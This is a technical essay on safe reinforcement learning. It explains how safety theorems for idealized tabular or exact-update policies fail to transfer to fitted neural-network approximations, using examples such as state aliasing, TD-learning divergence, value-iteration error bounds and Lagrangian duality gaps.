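# Safety guarantees that hold for idealized objects but not for fitted approximations

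## What a safety guarantee is a guarantee of

A safety guarantee for a machine-learning system is a mathematical statement that the system has some desirable property if stated assumptions hold. The property might be that a robot never enters a forbidden area, that the expected number of collisions stays below a limit, or that no small change to an image alters the label a network gives it. Researchers prove such guarantees in safe reinforcement learning (training systems that act step by step under safety limits), in formal verification, and in the theory of training language models from human judgements.

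In many of these theorems, X is an idealized object that nobody runs, such as a table with a separate entry for every situation, the best conceivable policy, or a network that computes with exact arithmetic. Engineers deploy a fitted approximation of it, usually a neural network trained on finite data and run on ordinary hardware.

An idealized object and its fitted approximation can behave quite differently. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) describes a method for training robots to avoid every safety violation. Its main theorem assumes finitely many states and an update rule that solves its optimization problem exactly. Under those assumptions, the expected level of violations falls to the lowest any policy can reach, which is zero wherever a violation-free policy exists. The trained networks controlled simulated robots with up to 88 continuous state variables. They finished at least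 98% of episodes without a violation on three easier tasks, but only 66%, 68% and 71% on three harder ones. These results don't contradict the theorem, which applies to the exact update. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong could not run that update because directly evaluating the expected level of violations for arbitrary policies is infeasible.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes AI systems that come with quantitative safety proofs, which it defines relative to a model of the world. A verifier shows that a system meets a safety specification under that model, so anyone who relies on the proof needs separate grounds for trusting the model.

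### Decision processes, policies and values

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning usually model problems as Markov decision processes. Each has states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to each state. A value function gives the expected total reward from each state onward under a particular policy.

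Later rewards normally count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview, gives an example with a factor of 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Harms are discounted in the same way, so with this factor a loss of 1 that lies 460 steps ahead counts for slightly less than 0.01 today.

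Two theorems about "safe" policies can guarantee quite different properties. A constrained Markov decision process adds costs for undesirable events and limits on those costs. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) distinguish seven common forms of the limit. One of the most popular forms limits the expected total cost. Ignoring discounting, a policy that causes ten violations in one episode out of ten, and none in the others, satisfies a limit of one expected violation per episode. Another form limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. The strictest forms require the cost to stay within its bound at every step with probability 1.

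### Tables and what replaces them

When states and actions are few, a computer can store a policy or value function as a table. In this tabular setting, an algorithm can correct the entry for one state without changing any other. If the transition probabilities are also known, dynamic programming computes the optimum exactly by working backwards from later states to earlier ones. *RECREG* (2026) hands control to a safe backup policy when the task policy would leave the safe region. Its exact mode assumes known transition probabilities and stores both policies as tables, and under these conditions its safety constraint holds from the start of training.

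Most tasks of interest have too many states to store a separate output for each one. A camera can produce more distinct images than there are atoms in the universe, and a robot will almost never see the same one twice. Function approximation represents the policy or value function with fewer parameters than there are states, so changing one parameter changes the output at many states. This lets a network respond sensibly to images that weren't in its training data, but it also means that its outputs can't be set independently.

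A value function over three states is a list of three numbers, or a point in three-dimensional space. A linear approximation with two parameters can represent only the points on a plane. If the true value function lies off that plane, the best approximation is its projection, the nearest point on the plane. Which point is nearest depends on the weight given to each state. Suppose two states with true values 0 and 10 must share one estimate. If both states have equal weight, the estimate with the least squared error is 5. If training visits the state worth 0 nine times as often as the other, the best estimate is 1, which is wrong by 9 for the rarer state.

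Realizability is the assumption that the chosen class contains the ideal object, so projection leaves it unchanged. When the assumption fails, the class is misspecified. Realizability is not enough without coverage, which means having training data from the states that matter. *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation* (2023) gives a minimal example with two states, in which all the data come from one. A single number can represent the true value of that state, so realizability holds trivially on the data, but no estimator can recover the value of the other state.

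### Verification and training from preferences

Formal verification seeks a proof that covers every case, while testing covers only the cases someone tried. A verifier is a program that takes a mathematical description of a system and tries to prove that it meets a specification, such as "for every input in this box, the output stays below 1". For a neural network, it can compute after each layer a region that must contain every result the inputs in the box could produce. If the last region meets the specification, the network meets it for every input in the box. A verifier is sound if everything it declares safe is safe, though it may fail to prove that some safe systems are safe. Other proofs rely on a certificate, a function whose properties imply safety. For example, the function might be negative at every unsafe state, start above zero and be unable to fall below zero as the system moves.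 *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, says formal verification provides "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions", but that current methods cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems.

Training from human preferences starts with a language model that can already write, called the reference policy. People pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model, a network that scores responses, to these choices. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for departing from the reference policy. In the vocabulary above, the prompt is a state and the response is an action. Wachi and colleagues count this among the emerging uses of safe reinforcement learning, since developers want to limit harmful output without losing helpfulness. Much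 of the theory concerns the exact optimum of this trade-off and assumes that the probability of each response to each prompt can be adjusted freely and separately, which isn't possible in any actual language model.

### Four sources of departure

Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, divide the error of a trained network into three parts. Approximation error is the shortfall of the best network in the class against the ideal predictor, because the class cannot express the ideal. Statistical error is the difference between loss on the training sample and loss on the population behind it, because data are finite. Optimization error is the amount by which the training algorithm stops short of the lowest loss attainable on the sample. In expectation they combine as

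excess loss ≤ approximation error + 2 × statistical error + optimization error.

The statistical term counts twice because a sample can make the trained network look better than it is and the best alternative look worse. The formula has no term for rounding, the fourth source of departure, because it treats the network as a function on the real numbers, while the computer evaluates a slightly different function.

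The loss in this inequality is an average over the population, so a small total still allows large errors on rare inputs. Jiao and colleagues point out that many analyses assume training finds the exact minimum on the sample, which makes the optimization term zero. This assumption simplifies the proof but is hard to check for a deep network.

Several of these departures usually occur together. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tests its method on humanoid and aerial robots, acknowledges that its experiments do not meet either of the theorem's conditions on the number of trial runs and step size. It also acknowledges that its learned value estimates and repeated optimizer steps introduce biases for which it has no tight bounds.

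Wagner and colleagues went further and measured part of their gap. They compared the improvement in cost that their simplified update predicts with the improvement it achieves, and found the prediction accurate. But they made the comparison on the same samples, so it tests the optimizer's simplifications but not sampling error, which may well be the larger problem. They attribute the remaining violations partly to rare cost signals and noisy gradients from finite samples, since competing methods also fall short of near-perfect safety on the hard tasks.

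### Two cells

A toy example isolates approximation error. A robot stands in one of two cells. In cell A, only "left" is safe, and in cell B, only "right" is safe. A table that lists "left" for A and "right" for B always gives a safe action.

Now give the robot a policy that cannot tell A from B. It has to go left with the same probability p in both. In A it fails with probability 1 − p, in B with probability p. If the two cells are equally likely, the chance of failure is

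½(1 − p) + ½p = ½,

whatever p is. A billion more training examples would not move this figure, because all that data can do is help choose p. A better optimizer or exact arithmetic would be equally useless.

*From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026), a theoretical paper on multi-step reasoning, proves a general version. If two contexts look identical to a predictor but call for different responses, the predictor's error in at least one of them is at least half the distance between those responses. This follows from the triangle inequality. The predictor gives the same answer in both contexts, so its two errors must add up to at least the distance between the correct responses. For the cells, the safe probabilities of going left are 1 and 0, so the policy must be off by at least ½ in at least one cell.

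In reinforcement learning, state aliasing means that different states look the same to the agent. It also occurs outside toy problems. For example, a photograph of a door may match many doors in a building. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) uses the example of two dark rooms, one with a treasure and one with a tiger. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a policy that always takes the action "enter", the treasure room is worth 10 and the tiger room 0. Because the agent observes only "dark" in either room, both get the same estimate of 5, which is wrong for both.

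A learned representation can cause the same problem even when the sensors work well. In a four-state example in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (2021), a representation maximizes its training objective but merges two states that need different actions. Planning with that representation earns a return of 0.5, while the optimum is 1.0. *Revisiting Estimation Bias in Policy Gradients for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) identifies this risk in any network that compresses high-dimensional states into a few features. Further training may separate the merged states if the network's input still distinguishes them. It can't do this for the robot in the two cells until someone gives the robot an input that distinguishes the cells.

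### From the ideal to the fitted

When people treat a theorem about an idealized object as evidence about a deployed system, they rely on an inference that they seldom write out:

1. The idealized object is safe.
2. The fitted approximation is close to the idealized object.
3. So the fitted approximation is nearly safe.

Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, lists a close relative among its practical pitfalls: "assuming tabular convergence transfers to neural networks".

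The theorem proves that the idealized object is safe if its assumptions hold. The claim that the fitted approximation is close to that ideal needs separate support, from measurement or an error bound. With two equally likely cells, that claim is false, because the blind policy takes the wrong action half the time.

Suppose, though, that 99 of every 100 visits are to A. The best blind policy now always goes left, so it agrees with the table on 99% of visits and is close to it by that measure. This fitted policy is safe if safety means a low average failure rate over the same mix of visits, since it fails on only 1% of them. But it is not safe if the robot must avoid harm in every state, because it always fails in B, where the table never does.

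The inference therefore also needs the assumption that objects close in the measured sense are close in safety (the continuity assumption). One way to make this precise is to require a constant K such that the failure rates of any two policies differ by at most K times the distance between them. For a single decision, K = 1 works if distance is the average disagreement and the failure rate is averaged over the same visits. Over many decisions, the K required can grow with the length of the task. For requirements of the form "never, in any state", no K works if distance is average disagreement.

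When closeness is measured in values, a small error can also reverse a policy's behaviour, because the policy switches actions at the point where their estimated values cross. Suppose the safe action has a true value of 1.000 and the unsafe one 0.991. The difference is small because it comes from a harm far in the future, which is discounted. Estimates of 0.995 for the safe action and 0.996 for the unsafe one are each within 0.005 of the truth, but a policy that picks the higher estimate picks the unsafe action.

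A deployed system can still be safe when the inference from the idealized object to the fitted approximation fails. Wagner and colleagues measured violation rates close to zero on their easier tasks, and *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that its guarantees are loose compared with the safety its robots achieved. In such cases, the evidence for safety comes mainly from the experiments.

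### Wrong specifications and changed conditions

Systems with guarantees can also cause harm for reasons unrelated to approximation. One reason is a wrong specification, where property P is not what people needed. If the designer mistakenly records "left" as the safe action in B, a table that follows the specification perfectly will fail in B every time, and a closer fit will only reproduce the mistake more accurately. Wagner and colleagues criticize cost limits above zero on these grounds, because such limits permit some violations by design. When they raised the limit from 0 to 15 for constrained policy optimization, an established method, its share of violation-free episodes on one driving task fell from 99% to 54%.

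Conditions can also change after deployment. If someone rebuilds the cells so that "right" becomes the safe action in A, the table fails, and so does everything fitted to it. These causes of failure can be distinguished by how the idealized object would have behaved. If the specification is wrong, the idealized object does harm even under the conditions the theorem assumes. If the conditions have changed, it does harm only under the new ones. If approximation caused the failure, the idealized object would have stayed safe.

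The causes can also combine. If A's share of visits drops from 99% to 50% and the safe actions stay the same, the table still never fails, but the policy that always goes left fails half the time instead of 1% of the time. The shift raises the failure rate only because the fitted policy was already wrong about B.

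## How a small fitting error becomes a large one

In the two cells, a fitting error spoiled one decision at a time. In longer tasks the error can also spread, because most methods for learning values use the estimate at one state to correct the estimate at another. How far it spreads depends on where the data come from and whether the policy changes along with the estimates. At a discount factor of 0.99, the known bounds range from about 7 to nearly 20,000 times the original error, and in some cases no finite bound exists.

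### Exact iteration

The value of a state is the expected reward for the next step plus the discounted value of the state that follows. The Bellman operator T turns this relation into an update. Given a table of estimates v, it computes a new entry for every state s:

(Tv)(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ E v(s′) ].

Here r(s, a) is the expected reward, γ is the discount factor and E v(s′) is the average estimate over the possible next states. Evaluating a fixed policy uses that policy's action instead of the maximum. The true values are the only table that T leaves unchanged, and value iteration approaches them by applying T repeatedly.

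This always works with exact tables. Suppose a table is wrong by at most 10 at every state. Neither averaging over next states nor taking the best action can produce an error above 10, and discounting multiplies the error by γ. So each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, which makes T a contraction in the largest-error norm. The largest error falls a hundredfold in 44 rounds when γ = 0.9 and in 459 rounds when γ = 0.99.

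### A projection after every round

When there are too many states for a table, a fitted method follows each application of T with a projection onto the model class. The projection usually minimizes a weighted average of squared errors. It never increases an error measured by that average, but it can increase the largest error, which the convergence argument above was about.

Suppose there are two states, both of which lead to the second state, and no rewards, so both true values are 0. The states have features 1 and 2, so a single parameter w gives the estimates w and 2w. At w = 0.5, the estimates are 0.5 and 1. With γ = 0.9, T changes both to 0.9. No w fits both values exactly, and the least-squares fit with equal weights is w = 0.54, which gives estimates of 0.54 and 1.08. Each round of applying T and refitting increases the estimates by 8%, so the larger one exceeds 100 after 60 rounds,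 even though w = 0 would represent the true values perfectly.

If the rounds converge, they end at a solution of the projected Bellman equation, v = ΠTv, where Π is the projection. This solution generally differs from the projection of the true values, because the method only projects targets built from its own estimates.

### Evaluating a fixed policy

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, identified a case in which the projection does no such damage. At each step, temporal-difference (TD) learning moves the estimate for the current state towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Using one estimate as part of the target for another is called bootstrapping. They proved that TD learning converges if the approximation is linear and the data come from running the policy under evaluation. The average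 then weights each state by how often the policy visits it in the long run. Under these weights T is a contraction in the average-error norm too, so projecting after applying T no longer undoes the contraction.

The size of the remaining error follows from Pythagoras. Let a be the distance from the true values to their projection, and e the distance from the true values to the TD solution. Then e² = a² + b², where b is the distance between the projection and the TD solution. Both of those points are projections of something T has produced, one from the true values and one from the TD solution, so b is at most γe. This gives e² ≤ a² + γ²e², or

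e ≤ a / √(1 − γ²).

The factor is about 2.3 at γ = 0.9 and about 7 at γ = 0.99. The paper's theorem has the looser factor 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99, and a footnote credits V. Papavassiliou with the tighter one. Looking several steps ahead before bootstrapping, as set by a parameter λ between 0 and 1, reduces the factor further. At γ = 0.99 it falls to about 2.4 for λ = 0.9, and to 1 for λ = 1, where the method stops bootstrapping.

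*Optimal oracle inequalities for solving projected fixed-point equations* (Mou, Pananjady and Wainwright, 2020) showed that the bound is tight up to a constant when the number of states exceeds roughly the square of the number of samples. With far more samples than states, a factor close to 1 is possible because one can estimate the whole table and then project it, but in that case there is little need for function approximation.

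The bound requires a fixed policy and a linear approximator. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy say that their analysis does not cover policies that change with the estimates. They also constructed a nonlinear approximator for a three-state chain, again without rewards, whose estimates diverge even on the policy's own data. They call the example "somewhat contrived" and leave open whether neural networks can behave this way.

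### Data from another policy

Off-policy learning evaluates one policy using data from another. This is attractive for safety because nobody has to run a dangerous policy to evaluate it. But it also removes the match between weights and visits that the last bound depends on.

van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, work through TD learning on the two states with features 1 and 2. Suppose the data contain only visits to the first state. Its estimate is w and its target is γ × 2w, so each update changes w in proportion to

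2γw − w = (2γ − 1)w.

If γ is above ½, each update pushes w further from 0. With γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.098, so 100 updates turn an initial 1 into more than 11,000. Raising the first estimate by 1 raises its target by 1.98, whereas in a table the target would stay fixed and the estimate would settle there.

Updates at the second state pull w back towards 0, and running the policy would produce many of them because the system stays in that state. But if the system never leaves the second state and γ = 0.99, w still diverges once about 4% of the updates are at the first state. *TD Convergence* (2023) adds a small chance that the process ends and finds that some stable mix of updates always exists, but that the first state's share must shrink as γ rises or that chance falls. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) uses the same features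 with data weights of 0.99 and 0.01, and the updates again move away from the true value. It warns that the problem could arise when inferring people's preferences from their choices, where the data follow the expert's behaviour but the updates follow a different chain of actions.

Baird's counterexample from 1995 has the same structure on a larger scale. It has seven states, two actions and no rewards. One action leads to one of the first six states at random, and the other leads to the seventh. *Gradient Q(σ, λ)* (2019) uses a version in which γ is 0.99, the data come from a policy that picks the first action six times out of seven, and the policy under evaluation always picks the second. The data therefore cover all seven states equally, while the evaluated policy would stay in the seventh. In the standard set-up, one shared parameter counts once in the estimates for the first six states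 and twice in the estimate for the seventh, just as w did. The approximator has eight parameters for seven states and could represent any table of values, so misspecification can't be the cause. The estimates diverge because an update at one state also changes the estimates for the others.

In their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data the "deadly triad". Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed that for any way of sampling states that ignores the system's own dynamics, there is some chain and some feature for which TD learning diverges.

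Even a method that converges can give a poor solution. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) recounts an example by Kolter with two states and features of 1 and 1.05 + ε. When ε is above zero, the function class cannot represent the values exactly, and the off-policy solution of the projected equation can be arbitrarily bad. *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation* shows that a better algorithm cannot fix this in general. Even with unlimited data on every state, an estimator that can tell states apart only by their features cannot guarantee a largest error below 2/(1 − γ) times that of the best fit, which is 200 times at γ = 0.99. Under the same conditions, the factor can be unbounded for errors averaged over the data.

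Deep reinforcement learning often combines all three parts of the triad and still works. Van Hasselt and colleagues studied how this happens on 57 Atari games, running 336 configurations three times on each game. They tested several variants of Q-learning as well as the standard version, which estimates the value of each action by assuming that the highest-valued action will follow. Rewards were between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. Estimates exceeded 100 in 61% of the runs with standard Q-learning. They frequently passed a million before falling back to a plausible size, but they did not grow without bound in any run.

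That is reassuring about the textbook form of divergence, but checking only that estimates have a plausible size is a weak test, since an estimate of 50 for a state worth 0 would pass. Larger networks were also less stable, even though they should behave more like tables. Impossible values became much rarer when the targets came from a target network, an occasionally updated copy of the network. In the two-state example, though, a target network only slows the divergence. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* combines a target network with a penalty on large parameters, but the penalty introduces its own error by pulling the estimates towards zero.

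Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008) prove in *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* that Q-learning with linear features converges if the data-collecting policy covers every possible greedy policy well, by a margin that grows with the discount factor γ. They say that this condition "will seldom be met in practice". If the features have the same length for all actions, the condition can hold only for γ below about 0.71.

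### Policies that follow the estimates

People mostly want values in order to choose actions. In approximate value iteration, each round applies T with its maximum, makes some error, and finally hands over a greedy policy, one that picks the action with the highest estimated value. If the error in every round is at most ε at every state, the policy's eventual loss compared with the optimum is at most

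2γε / (1 − γ)²

at any state. That is 180ε at γ = 0.9 and 19,800ε at γ = 0.99.

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is squared because two effects each contribute one. First, each round multiplies the old error by γ and adds up to ε, so the accumulated error can approach ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε at γ = 0.99. Second, the greedy policy can pick a wrong action when the errors change which action looks best, and it can repeat that choice at every later step. This reduces the return by up to 2γ/(1 − γ) times the error in the values, which is another factor of 198.

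If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the values lie between 0 and 100, so the loss can't exceed 100. The bound is therefore informative only if ε is below about 0.005. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, the fit has to be accurate to within 0.00005 at every state in every round.

*On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer and Lesner, 2012) shows that the bound is tight. Its example is a row of numbered states. In each state after the first, the agent can move one state down without penalty or stay and incur a penalty, so it should always move. In round k, the estimate for state k is too low by ε and the estimate for state k + 1 is too high by ε. In state k + 1, these errors make moving look worse than it is and staying look better. With penalties of the right size, the two actions tie. A policy that breaks the tie by staying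 will stay forever. For γ = 0.99, its penalty approaches 198ε per step, for a discounted total approaching 19,800ε.

These errors have to move up the row in step with the algorithm, which ordinary fitting errors are unlikely to do. The example proves that nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions or a different algorithm, but it doesn't show that typical losses come near it. Scherrer and Lesner changed the algorithm so that the agent cycles through the policies from all earlier rounds instead of using only the last one. This lowers the limit to 2γε/(1 − γ), or 198ε at γ = 0.99, but requires storing all those policies. *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies* (Lesner and Scherrer, 2013) extended the idea to a broader family of algorithms and proved that guarantee tight as well.

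The policy may also never converge, in which case a guarantee about its limit does not apply. Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, describe algorithms that cycle indefinitely between policies, because each policy changes the data, the new data change the estimates, and the new estimates favour another policy.

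### Average error and worst-case error

The bound of 19,800ε requires an error of at most ε at every state. Training minimizes the average error, which can be small despite a rare failure, as it was in cell B. For example, the mean error is 0.01 if the error is 1 on one percent of states and zero on the rest.

Suppose a robot can enter any of 100 rooms. Ninety-nine are worth 0.9, and their estimated values are exact. The last is dangerous and worth 0, but its estimated value is 1. The mean error across all the rooms is 0.01. A robot that picks the room with the highest estimate always enters the dangerous one and gets 0.9 less than it would in any other room. The mean error over the rooms it visits is 1. If the dangerous room accounted for one in a million visits in the training data, the measured mean error would be 0.000001, but the robot would behave the same way.

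Errors that would average out no longer do so when a policy picks the action with the highest estimate. Maximization favours states with high estimates, and an estimate can be high because the state is good or because the estimate is wrong. This happens even in ordinary states. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and their estimates are independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The expected error of each estimate is zero, yet the highest estimate is +1 in 1,023 cases out of 1,024. Bootstrapping then passes the excess back to earlier states. If maximization adds 0.1 at every state in every round, the estimates end up 10 too high at a discount factor of γ = 0.99. A uniform excess would not change the ranking of actions, but real errors are uneven and tend to be larger for actions that are rare in the data. For the same reason, policies that minimize an estimated cost favour actions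 whose harms are underestimated. Learned safety values and reward models have the same problem.

One remedy is to choose the action with one set of estimates and evaluate it with another, so that an error that makes an action look best doesn't also inflate its value. In the Atari experiments, van Hasselt and colleagues tested a variant that does this but still evaluates the action with the network being trained. The share of runs with impossible values fell from 61% to 33%. Using separate estimates reduces the bias, but it can't add information about a room that hardly appears in the data.

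Average error can support a guarantee if the training data cover the states that relevant policies visit. If no relevant policy visits any state more than C times as often as the training data do, the mean error under such a policy is at most C times the mean error in training. C is called a concentrability coefficient. In the rooms example, C is 100, so the bound allows exactly the error of 1 that occurs. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, describe the assumption that C is finite as "quite limiting". The assumption also has to hold for policies that nobody knows before training.

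### Good representations that are not good enough

Du and colleagues proved that features may not solve the problem even if they fit the values closely at every state, including the rare ones. They consider tasks with H steps, d features and a total reward of at most 1, and assume that a linear function of the features approximates the values of every policy to within an error of the order of √(H/d). With 100 steps and 10,000 features, this error is about 0.1, up to a constant. For some of these tasks, any algorithm needs a number of trials that grows exponentially with H to find a near-optimal policy. This holds even if the system is deterministic and the agent already knows all its transitions and has only the rewards to learn.

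A binary tree shows why. Thirty choices between left and right lead to about a billion leaves. If only one leaf has the reward and the features are just inaccurate enough to hide which one, the agent can only try leaves one at a time. Du and colleagues argue that the result also applies to neural networks, because they can represent linear functions.

They left open whether an exact representation would help. Weisz and colleagues soon showed that learning can take exponentially many samples even when the optimal values are exactly linear in the features. Their proof used tasks with an enormous number of actions. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (2021) proved that the difficulty remains even if the best action is always better than the others by a fixed margin. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) derived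 both results from a general measure of how hard a task is to learn.

These theorems concern the hardest task in a class, and the positive results show what makes other tasks easier. According to Du and colleagues, Lattimore and Szepesvári found an algorithm that tolerates errors below roughly Du's threshold if the learner has a simulator it can start from any state. With such a simulator, exactly linear optimal values and a fixed margin also suffice. Wen and Van Roy showed that in deterministic systems with exactly linear optimal values, a moderate number of trials is enough without the simulator or the margin.

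Other positive results assume that the model class is closed under the Bellman operator, meaning that T maps every member of the class to another member. The projection then changes nothing, and the exact argument applies again. Closure is a much stronger assumption than realizability, which only requires the class to contain the final values.

*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) gives one of the newest guarantees of this kind. Its algorithm learns purely by interaction and seeks a policy that performs well under the worst transition probabilities within a set distance of the real ones. The algorithm's average shortfall per episode tends to zero at a rate that depends on the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension rather than on the number of states or actions. This dimension measures how complicated the errors of candidate value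 functions can be on the states the learner visits, and the guarantee is useful where it is small. Ghosh and colleagues note that common function classes are not closed under the worst-case version of T, which makes the approximation error hard to control. They also assume that the worst case contains no transition that is impossible in the training environment, because otherwise the learner may need exponentially many samples. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover dangers that can arise only after deployment.

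## Limits on expected cost when policies are networks

Developers who want to keep a system's harms low can formulate its training as a constrained Markov decision process with a limit on expected total cost. Researchers understand the best achievable value of such problems well, and much of what they know still applies when the policy is a network instead of a table. They have proved far less about whether the trained policy stays within the limit.

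### From a limit to a price

Let R(π) be the expected discounted reward of a policy π, C(π) its expected discounted cost and d the limit. The task is to maximize R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d. Most methods replace the limit with a price λ ≥ 0 on each unit of cost (a Lagrange multiplier, unrelated to the λ of TD learning) and maximize the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d).

For a fixed multiplier λ ≥ 0, maximizing L is ordinary reinforcement learning with r − λc as the reward for each step. If a policy keeps to the limit, the penalty in L is zero or negative, so its L is at least its reward. The maximum of L over all policies is therefore at least the best reward available within the limit, whatever the value of λ. The dual optimum is the lowest such maximum over all λ ≥ 0, and the duality gap is the amount by which it exceeds the best reward within the limit.

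Suppose a robot can take a fast route over an unsafe bridge, with reward 10 and cost 1, or a detour with reward 4 and cost 0. Its expected cost may be at most ½. If the robot has to commit to one route, only the detour meets the limit, so the constrained optimum is 4. The Lagrangian is 10 − ½λ for the fast route and 4 + ½λ for the detour. The larger of the two is lowest at λ = 6, where both equal 7, so the duality gap is 3. If the robot may choose by a fair coin toss, its expected reward is 7 and its expected cost is ½, so the duality gap is zero.

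### Why the gap vanishes over all policies

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) that the coin toss generalizes. This isn't obvious, because expected reward is not a concave function of the action probabilities. The probabilities at successive steps multiply, so averaging two policies state by state can produce a policy whose value is quite different from the average of their values.

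The proof describes a policy by its occupancy measure, the share of discounted time it spends taking each action in each state:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(state s and action a at step t).

The total reward is the sum of r(s, a)ρ(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ. The total cost has the same form, so both are linear in ρ. The achievable occupancy measures form a convex set, so any weighted average of two of them is the occupancy measure of some policy. A policy with occupancy measure ρ takes action a in state s with probability ρ(s, a) divided by the sum of ρ(s, a′) over all actions a′.

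Plotting the best achievable reward against the limit shows the effect. For the robot that must commit to one route, the plot is a step, at 4 for limits below 1 and at 10 from there on. The straight line between the two routes passes through 7 at a limit of ½, which is 3 above the step. Convexity raises the plot to this line and makes it concave. A straight line can then touch the plot at the actual limit without going below it anywhere, and the slope of that line is the right Lagrange multiplier. The theorem also requires bounded rewards and Slater's condition, which is that some policy meets every limit with room to spare.

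The recipe for recovering the policy sets the action probabilities separately at each state, which a table allows but a network generally doesn't.

### The bound for networks

Paternain and colleagues extended the result to any class of policies that is rich enough. They call a class ε-universal if, for every possible policy, it has a member whose action probabilities differ from that policy's by at most ε in total at every state. Let P* be the constrained optimum over all policies and D the dual optimum when training can only use members of the class. In terms of costs, their theorem is

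P* ≥ D ≥ P* − (B₀ + λB) ε / (1 − γ),

where B₀ and B are the largest possible reward and cost per step, and λ is the optimal price for a slightly tighter limit. With several limits, their prices are added together.

The proof first bounds how far small differences in action can spread. At each step, the network's choice adds at most ε to the difference between the two distributions over states and actions, so the difference can reach 2ε at the second step and 3ε at the third. Its discounted average over time is at most ε/(1 − γ). This bounds the difference between occupancy measures, which are shares of time. A bound on total reward requires dividing by 1 − γ again, and the proof omits this step. Because the paper defines values as discounted sums, the denominator should be (1 − γ)².

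A simple case confirms that the factor is missing. A robot earns 1 per step until it picks the wrong one of two actions, after which it earns nothing. At γ = 0.99, a perfect policy is worth 100. Suppose the network can't give any action a probability below 0.0005, so it can match every policy to within ε = 0.001. Its best policy is worth 95.3, a loss of 4.7. If the cost limit is too loose to matter, its Lagrange multiplier is zero and the printed formula bounds the loss at only 0.1. With the extra factor, the bound is 10.

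The main conclusion still holds after the correction, since the loss still vanishes as ε goes to zero, but the requirement on the network becomes 100 times stricter at γ = 0.99. If rewards and costs are at most 1 per step and the Lagrange multiplier is 5, ε must be below about 0.000017 to guarantee a loss below 1. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) repeats the bound with only one factor of 1/(1 − γ).

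Under the definition, a neural network cannot make ε as small as desired when states are continuous, although both papers argue that a large enough one can. An ordinary network's output changes continuously with its input, while an ideal policy may switch abruptly from "always left" to "always right". Close to the switch, the network gives almost the same answer on both sides. As with the two cells, it must be off by about half the distance between the correct answers, so ε is at least 1 however large the network is.

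The proof still works under a weaker assumption, that the network matches the ideal policy on average over the states the ideal policy visits. Errors in a narrow band around a switch then add little to the average. This assumption is much more plausible for real networks, but it brings back the coverage problem.

Paternain and colleagues also point out that many networks for continuous actions output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance. Such a network can't represent a policy that steers left or right around an obstacle with equal probability, because a single bell curve centred between the two also assigns probability to driving straight ahead. Constrained problems often need this kind of mixture, as the example of the two routes showed.

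One experiment tested the theory on a small grid with two bridges, one of them unsafe. The agent received 10 for reaching the goal and −1 for each step before that, and it had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability even though the shortest path crossed it. The duality gap effectively vanished when the agent used one table entry per cell and an exact search for the best path at each weight on the safety constraint. The gap shrank more slowly when a single gradient step replaced the search. In both cases the agent learned to use the safe bridge.

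Then they made groups of neighbouring cells share an entry, as the two cells A and B did. The duality gap grew with the size of the groups, and with very large groups the agent could not learn a successful policy. This matches the theorem's prediction on one small map, but the reported measure is the duality gap, which doesn't show how often the agents with coarser groups crossed the unsafe bridge.

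### The right value with the wrong policy

The robot that must commit to one route shows how little a duality bound can reveal about safety. Its dual optimum is 7, which equals the constrained optimum over all policies, including those that toss coins, so the theorem holds with no loss. Yet the most reward the robot can get within the limit is 4. The theorem allows this gap because it compares the dual optimum of the restricted class with the constrained optimum over all policies, not with the best policy in the class that keeps to the limit.

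Allowing randomized policies doesn't solve the problem of finding a safe one. At the correct Lagrange multiplier of 6, the Lagrangian is the same for the fast route, the detour and every mixture of the two. Even an optimizer that maximizes it perfectly may therefore return the fast route, which has twice the permitted cost.

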